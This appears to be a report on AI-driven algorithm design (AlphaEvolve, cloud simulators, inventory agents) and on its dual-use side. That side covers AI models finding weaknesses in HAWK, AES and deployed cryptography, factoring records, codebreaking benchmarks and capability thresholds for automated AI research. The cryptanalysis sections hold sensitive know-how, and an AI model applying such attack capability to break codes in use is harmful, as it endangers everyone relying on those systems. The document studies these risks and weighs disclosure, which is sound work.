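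The same group, working with outside researchers, reports a gain that needs no changes to a solver's code. It had language models choose settings for mixed-integer solvers and revise them after each run. On five standard types of problem, the chosen settings improved on Gurobi's defaults by 32% to 86%, using a measure that rewards early narrowing of the gap between the best solution found and the bound. A firm that has already tuned its solver would probably gain less.

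### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. The best-known result is a heuristic for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A poor assignment can waste capacity by filling a machine's processors while half of its memory sits idle. By May 2025 the heuristic had been in use for over a year and, according to Google DeepMind, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. At Google's scale, that could be worth far more than a large gain on a small system.

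AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices. Google included the change in a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU, after the new circuit passed tests that it computed the same results as the old one. The system also made one matrix routine used in AI training 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. If "23% faster" means a speed-up of 1.23, the formula above implies that the routine took about 5% of training time. Both figures are consistent with a real gain, but the 1% is a much better measure of what Google saved.

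A year later, Google DeepMind published an update describing AlphaEvolve as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design. The update also listed further gains inside Google and among its customers.

| Application | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| DeepConsensus, which corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
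| A neural network for planning power flows | feasible answers up from 14% to over 88% |
| Circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor | error 10 times lower than earlier optimised circuits |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |
| Molecular simulation at Schrödinger | about 4 times faster |

Some of these gains are closer to practical use than others. FM Logistic's saving of over 15,000 kilometres a year is in an operating business. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the original routes totalled about 144,000 kilometres a year, roughly what one or two long-distance lorries drive, so the project probably covered a small part of the company's work. The power-flow result measures how often a neural network gives feasible answers, and the update names no grid operator that uses it. An operator would also need another method for the cases without a feasible answer, which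 make up as much as 12% of the total.

Google has continued this work in scientific fields including quantum computing. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) reports that teams of AI agents can improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof, can confirm that a faster algorithm still meets its specification. Whether the algorithm helps a chemist also depends on the hardware available to run it.

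Google published all the AlphaEvolve figures itself. Customers supplied some of the evidence, and named managers at Schrödinger and the sequencing company PacBio endorse the results, but neither announcement mentions an outside group that measured a gain. Google DeepMind's first announcement also does not explain how the company calculated the 0.7% figure. A convincing measurement would run the old and new heuristics on comparable groups of machines over the same period, since the mix of jobs changes from month to month. The heuristic stayed in use for over a year, which is some evidence in its favour, because Google's engineers had good reason to remove it if it caused trouble. The announcements also omit failed attempts, as many announcements of AI discoveries do.

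Outsiders can now test AlphaEvolve more easily. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reports that the company opened it in July to customers beyond its early testers. Customers still have to supply the starting program and the scorer.

### Cloud simulators

University researchers have published more detail about how such gains arise. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve on most of eleven problems from computer systems research. Most runs took a few hours and cost at most $20. In nearly every case, they scored the programs in a simulator because testing on a real system would have been far slower.

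One problem concerns spot machines, which are spare computers that cloud companies rent out at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take back at any moment. A user with a deadline wants to use them as much as possible and pay full price only when necessary. Suppose a job needs 10 hours of computing and is due in 20. Under the best published rule, Uniform Progress, the job should advance by half an hour for every hour that passes, so four hours of work should be done after eight hours. If only three are done, the user takes a spot machine if one is available and a full-price machine otherwise.

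This rule can waste money when spot machines keep becoming unavailable. If a machine needs 10 minutes to set up and becomes unavailable after 15, the user pays for 15 minutes and gets five minutes of work. The evolved rule accounts for how stable spot machines have been recently and how much spare time remains. In the example, 12 hours remain for seven hours of work, so the rule can wait for a more reliable machine. It increased average cost savings by 7% over Uniform Progress, and by up to 16.7% on individual records of past availability, without missing a deadline.

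The simulator covered many combinations of deadline, set-up delay, region and type of processor. But it replays past records, so it can't show how cloud companies or other customers would react if many people adopted the new rule and waited for the same stable machines. The test was also not fully held out, because the search received scores on 30% of the records and the final 7% figure comes from the full set, which includes those records.

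Cheng and colleagues then extended the problem to several regions with different prices. No published rule existed for this version, so they compared the evolved rule with their own adaptation of Uniform Progress. Their results table lists a 26% cost reduction, but the improvement is given as roughly 30% and as 48% elsewhere in the paper. *Let the Barbarians In*, a follow-up by the same team for ACM SIGOPS, reports 17% for the multi-region problem. All four figures show an improvement, but its size is too uncertain for a company to use in its budget.

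A second problem comes from running large AI models made of many parts called experts. Each request uses only some of the experts, so the graphics processors that hold popular ones can become overloaded. The software has to copy popular experts and spread the copies evenly. The evolved program sorts the experts by load and assigns them in a zigzag. Given three processors and loads of 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1, it assigns 9, 8 and 7 from left to right, then 3, 2 and 1 from right to left, so every processor gets a load of 10.

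DeepSeek's public program took 540 milliseconds to rearrange the experts, a private one from a leading AI lab took 19.6, and the evolved program took 3.7. The private program was probably not in the models' training data, although both programs use the same zigzag. All three programs balanced the load equally well, with the average processor doing 66% as much work as the busiest. Better balance could have let the processors complete more work, but the search reduced only the time needed to rearrange the experts. If a service rearranges its experts once a minute, going from 19.6 milliseconds to 3.7 saves about 0.03% of each minute.

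The simulator for this problem is 168 lines long and uses two public text collections to imitate changing demand. It can therefore compare placement programs quickly, but a company would still have to measure their effect on its own service.

In database scheduling, the gain depended on removing a constraint that working systems often face. The task is to order transactions so that they rarely need the same data at the same moment. When the program had to decide quickly, without knowing which data each transaction would use, the search only rediscovered the best published method, which may have been in the models' training data. When the program could analyse a whole batch in advance and take longer to decide, it found schedules that finished in 34% less time. This approach suits databases that process transactions in batches, but not those that must answer customers immediately.

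### Inventory decisions with people

Research on inventory control has tested AI working with people, as companies often use it. For *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 1,320 instances, 600 of them with real demand data. In each, a shop manager orders a single product period by period without knowing future demand. Deliveries may be late or never arrive, and customers who find the shelf empty don't come back for the missing item.

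The classical method estimates demand from past sales and sets a target stock level. If each sale earns 4 and keeping an unsold unit for one period costs 1, the shop should hold enough to meet demand in about 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of periods. If demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20 and orders arrive immediately, the target is about 117. This calculation is sound as long as future demand resembles past demand, but a shop that uses winter sales to set its swimwear stock will order too little for summer.

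A language model can read the product description and the date, and may detect that an expected delivery has not arrived. But it sometimes treats random variation as a change in demand, and it fails to keep track of orders still on their way. Baek and colleagues therefore tried several combinations. The table shows normalised profit scores for Gemini 3 Flash, where higher is better.

| How orders are chosen | 1,320 instances | Classroom experiment |
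|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.445 | 0.376 |
| Language model | 0.494 | – |
| Model estimates demand, classical method orders | 0.501 | – |
| Classical method recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.482 |
| Classical method recommends, person decides | – | 0.466 |
| Model decides, person gives occasional advice | – | 0.464 |
| Model recommends, person decides | – | 0.534 |

(In the last two rows, the model also sees the classical method's recommendation. The two columns cover different instances, so only scores within a column are comparable.)

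On the full set, the best combination scored 21% higher than the classical method alone. Part of that gain is due to the classical method being a simple baseline. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist could add a statistical test for sudden changes in demand, but they doubt that one general method could cover every case.

In the classroom experiment, 69 people each played three instances, with a different form of AI help in each. They did best when they saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before making the decision themselves. Their score of 0.534 was about 11% higher than the same model scored alone. People helped mainly when they noticed something the model had missed, such as a lost order. Baek and colleagues estimate that, depending on the instance, at least 30% to 60% of participants did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

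The researchers preregistered the experiment, stating their planned analysis in advance, and assigned the forms of help at random, so it is stronger evidence about people than a company's account of its own success. But the experiment was a game with three products, and an experienced stock manager who handles thousands may not have time to read the model's reasoning for each one.

### Benchmark rank and practical gains

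None of these studies tests whether models that rank higher on a benchmark bring larger gains in practice. Google's announcements describe one system. Bader and colleagues used one model, so their results can't show whether a lower-ranked model would have done worse. Cheng and colleagues warn that different students ran the case studies with different settings, which makes comparisons between the case studies unreliable.

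The follow-up at ACM SIGOPS compares systems more evenly, though still in simulators. It tests OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 on ten problems, for up to 100 rounds each. OpenEvolve won most often, in 9 of the 20 comparisons. GEPA did much better with GPT-5, while ShinkaEvolve did better with Gemini. OpenEvolve's full strategy had come last in Gupta and colleagues' earlier large study of search strategies, so a company relying on that ranking would not have chosen OpenEvolve.

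A direct test would be to give models from different places on a leaderboard the same working program, budget and reviewers, then run the resulting programs beside the old one and compare the savings with the models' ranks. The models would need to differ widely in ability, because small differences in rank among the top few could easily fail to predict savings even if the benchmark separated strong models from weak ones very well. The test would also need many programs, because a single program may happen to suit one model.

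### What deployment adds

Designing algorithms is only part of the work of building systems. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems and found that designing and evaluating algorithms took up 41.6% of their research time. Even if AI did both instantly, a project would finish at most 1.7 times as fast.

Much of the remaining work is deciding what the program should achieve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, observes that many details of an experiment emerge only once people see early results. It also describes an interactive tool its researchers built to help users set up and monitor their runs.

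A score can also encode a preference that nobody intended. In one of Cheng and colleagues' case studies, a program rearranges the rows and columns of a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The score combined the share of text reused, $h$, with the program's running time in seconds, $t$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + t}.$$

Cutting the running time from three seconds to one raises this score by 0.125, as much as increasing reuse by 25 percentage points. For a large table, the extra reuse could matter far more than saving two seconds, but a search guided by the score might still select the faster program. Cheng and colleagues say they found it hard to choose such weights, and suggest that future systems could learn them by asking people which of two solutions they prefer.

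Data also change after a program goes into use. A spot-machine rule that Cheng and colleagues evolved using only one pattern of availability did worse on other patterns. A company using such a rule would need to keep comparing it with a simple alternative and be ready to switch back. VieCut's users can retune its new cut-offs for their own networks, but they have to notice when retuning is necessary.

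Complicated programs make this harder. In Cheng and colleagues' simplified listings, the spot-machine rule grew from about 25 lines to about 45, with several new settings. If a cloud company changes its prices, an engineer has to work out which of those settings still make sense. Google DeepMind cites readable code as an advantage of its data-centre heuristic, and the VieCut agent was instructed to reject small gains that added a lot of complexity. A benchmark that scores only speed does not measure how readable or simple the code is.

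The amount of checking should depend on how much damage an error could do. A bad rule for spot machines can make a job late, but the user can replace the rule the same day. A mistake in a chip circuit is permanent once the chip is made, so Google had to run its tests before then. A person approved every change to VieCut before the team accepted it.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decisions the program makes in daily use. In the most profitable form of the inventory experiment, a person approved each order and could be held responsible for it. When the model placed the orders and people only gave advice every four periods, responsibility was less clear, and the score (0.464) was no better than when the model worked alone (0.482).

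## Dual-use risks and whether benchmarks give warning of them

Skill at search and algorithm design is dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. A faster method for a hard mathematical problem might help a delivery firm or break a code whose security depends on the problem being hard. Faster programs for training AI help developers build stronger models, whether or not anyone knows how to make those models safe.

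### Why codes depend on hard problems

Secure websites rely on public-key cryptography. Anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt the message or produce the signature. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the public key contains a number $N$, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is faster than finding 53 and 61 from 3,233. For a 617-digit $N$, a common size today, no published method would find the primes in a useful time on ordinary computers.

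Most combinatorial benchmark scores are little guide to whether a system can find secret keys. A delivery route 1% longer than the shortest is still useful, but a key with 1% of its digits wrong normally decrypts nothing. NP-hardness also doesn't guarantee that a code is secure, because it concerns a problem's worst instances, and a secure code needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

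Discoveries about algorithms can still affect codes indirectly. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a result in pure theory, but new attacks on certain lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, already use it. Lattice problems are a leading foundation of post-quantum cryptography, the codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, formed in November to assess such findings. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions these attacks in a footnote and describes their running time as only slightly better than exponential.

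### The HAWK signature scheme

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme from an international team that includes researchers at Leiden University. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of a competition for new signature standards (NIST, 2026, *Nine Candidates*). By July HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and about $100,000 in model use. The one researcher involved had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

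Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits. The best known attack on a key with $b$ bits of strength takes about $2^b$ steps, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of steps fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's public program is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on this version, using a 96-core server.

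Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, but they offer much less protection than the designers intended. Doubling the key size would restore that protection but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk, and NIST holds these competitions partly to find such flaws before deployment. SIKE, an earlier candidate, also had a serious flaw that went unnoticed until the fourth round, when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

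The same model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for parties who already share a secret key. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type, but it works only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It also requires about $2^{105}$ chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out. The model took a week to produce the result, and two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because anyone can run it.

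Each result cost about $100,000, but Anthropic does not say how many attempts found nothing. The true cost of finding a flaw like HAWK's could therefore be much higher.

### RSA-260 and RSA-896

In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers for people to try to factor. Two were factored in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number from the list. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) credits Claude with helping.

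There is little evidence about AI's part in the first record, because Scientific American found that Lu had explained very little about the method. AI's part in the second record is clearer. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU-year is one year of computing on one graphics processor, so this is equivalent to about 1,100 processors running for all ten days. The second record therefore came from good engineering and a lot of hardware, with no sign of new mathematics.

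The usual formula for the work that the best published method needs to factor a large $N$ is roughly

$$W(N) = \exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

It gives the following rough comparison, which ignores memory and other practical limits.

| Number to factor | Bits | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 | 862 | 0.4 times |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 1 |
| An old RSA key | 1,024 | 30 times |
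| A common RSA key today | 2,048 | 35 billion times |

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks the records, gives the same figure for 2,048 bits. If RSA-896 takes 30 GPU-years, a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion, so the records do not threaten keys of that size. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also says that ordinary computers cannot break such keys. A 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, which a large company could afford, so anyone still using one has good reason to replace it.

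These estimates hold only for the published method. A better algorithm would change the formula, and that possibility became much more pressing in December.

### Weaknesses in codes already in use

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

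Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not name the affected systems. The companies are also withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether RSA is affected. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether they all did.

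Shortly before these disclosures, Schneier (2026) stressed in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a publishable result is very different from one that breaks the encryption on real traffic. One example is a quantum algorithm from Anthropic's separate research on lattices. For some structured lattices, its running time grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ is the size of each component of the lattice. This growth is far slower than experts had expected. But NIST's two main lattice standards fix $n$ at 256 and add more components for greater strength.

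At that size, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the older ones. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not be nearly enough. Like the new 3SUM algorithm, the discovery concerns how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem, and it has no practical use yet. CIRG expects improvements soon but still recommends moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

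### Optimisation tasks and automated AI research

AI developers also watch for when models can greatly speed up AI research. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a small example. A model that made many larger improvements without help could shorten the time between generations of models, which would leave less time to test each one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps every researcher at the company as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The upper one, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its comparable threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

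Neither company can measure these abilities directly, so optimisation tasks serve as partial evidence. These tasks have clear scores, and a company can estimate how long an expert would need to match a given result. One of Anthropic's tasks is to speed up kernels for graphics processors. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up, more than double its result with the standard one.

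Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached the threshold. Most of its automatic tests could no longer rule the ability out, so it also surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

A low score on such a task is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that can't speed up a kernel is unlikely to automate AI research, but one that can may still choose poor experiments or misread the results. Once models routinely pass these tests, the decision depends on expert judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check.

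### Did any score foreshadow HAWK?

People who treat general progress as an early warning can point to how late scores on specialised tests rise. According to Anthropic, language models went in one year from failing to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. For much of that year, scores on a codebreaking test could have stayed near zero while results in mathematics and programming contests kept improving. In September 2026, three months before the government's warning, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break public-key encryption, based on its progress in mathematics.

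The opposing view is that only a test of codebreaking is informative about codebreaking. Until recently such tests were poor, and many used toy ciphers or puzzles with deliberate flaws. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) is much better. Its 191 tasks are mostly drawn from schemes that entered NIST's competitions. The model receives a scheme's source code and submits an attack program, which the scorer runs against fresh secret keys, so a lucky guess or a plausible argument gets no credit.

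Practical attacks exist for 49 of the schemes. The five models tested each broke between 32 and 42 of these, and the researchers studied the models' working to separate remembered attacks from rediscovered ones. The researchers had found no published practical attack on the other 142 schemes, and each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently found an attack on a scheme called SpoC that was new as far as the researchers know.

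The results on weakened versions of these schemes are less reliable, because weakening a scheme sometimes introduced an unintended flaw that the models exploited. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, but anyone can check an attack by running it.

HAWK is a difficult case for both sides. The main events of 2025 and 2026 happened in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | ALE-Agent wins an AtCoder heuristic contest outright |
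| May 2026 | HAWK reaches the third round of NIST's competition |
| June 2026 | Anthropic privately tells HAWK's designers about the attack |
| July 2026 | OpenAI wins both divisions of the AtCoder finals |
| July 2026 | Anthropic publishes the attack, and *CryptanalysisBench* appears |
| December 2026 | The US government warns about codes in use |

No public combinatorial score gave a usable warning. The December contest win showed that AI systems were improving at search, but ALE-Agent ran on models from OpenAI and Google, and the task of planning apple-making machines had no evident connection to lattices. Most benchmark makers couldn't have tested Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

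Industrial scores could even have been falsely reassuring. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model from that summer, gave no feasible answer on 31% of the large instances in *FrontierOR*. The average score matters most to a firm, which needs a scheduling program that works nearly every time. But a codebreaker can fail a thousand times and needs to succeed only once, so the best result from many attempts is a better guide to the risk of misuse.

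The specialised benchmark gave no warning either, because it appeared after Anthropic had found the attack. HAWK was also still a candidate, while the schemes in *CryptanalysisBench* from NIST's main post-quantum process had already been eliminated or withdrawn.

The closest thing to a public warning came from human experts. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on NIST's mailing list, quotes a message saying that a primary challenge for HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign, would be understanding their "relatively novel security assumptions". The remark did not mention AI.

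The specialised evidence better predicted what came next. In July, Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider how to respond if a model found weaknesses with an immediate effect on real systems. By December, two companies had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography in use, though they said there was no immediate threat. HAWK was a more specific warning of this than any contest result, but even that warning may have reached the public late. VandeHei says the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer.

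A low score can also mislead if the model did not try hard enough. In the AES project, Claude at first kept concluding that it could not improve on the known attacks. A researcher then told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude redesigned its set-up to look for new ideas, and three more days of work on the seven-round version produced the key idea. A benchmark that used only the first prompt would have recorded a failure.

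### Publishing benchmarks, attacks and evolved code

Fluri and colleagues released their benchmark so that people can track AI's codebreaking ability and test new schemes before anyone relies on them. The example of HAWK supports the second reason, since a flaw found during a competition does far less harm than one found after deployment. A break in a scheme already in use affects every system built on it and may also expose old messages, and replacing the scheme can take years.

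Publication also helps attackers to some extent. Code evolution needs a program that automatically recognises a successful attack, and developers could also use such a program to train models to break codes. The choice of targets in *CryptanalysisBench* limits this danger. Most targets are schemes that NIST did not adopt, and the hardest tasks use weakened versions of ciphers such as AES, so solving one would not break the full cipher.

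Libraries of routing or packing instances carry much less risk, because a better answer to one of them doesn't put anyone's messages at risk. The risk from evolved code varies more. A faster minimum-cut program mainly helps people who study networks. A faster kernel for training AI helps every developer who can run it, including careless ones, and its publisher can't withdraw it after release.

Anthropic published code for an attack on HAWK, which nobody had deployed, and the public program works only on the small version. But Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their methods against codes in use secret, and both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Whether an attack threatens a deployed system is a more sensible test for publication than whether an AI found it.

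Secrecy also has drawbacks. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because rivals could make the same discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Some intelligence officials have a different concern, that China could steal the companies' unpublished work. A pause in research would leave less to steal, but it could give defenders less warning if somebody else finds the same weakness.

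CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Reports of failed attacks reveal less to an attacker than a working method does, and they would help engineers decide which codes to trust. They would also show how many attempts were behind the HAWK result, which matters because one success for $100,000 means something different after two attempts than after two hundred.
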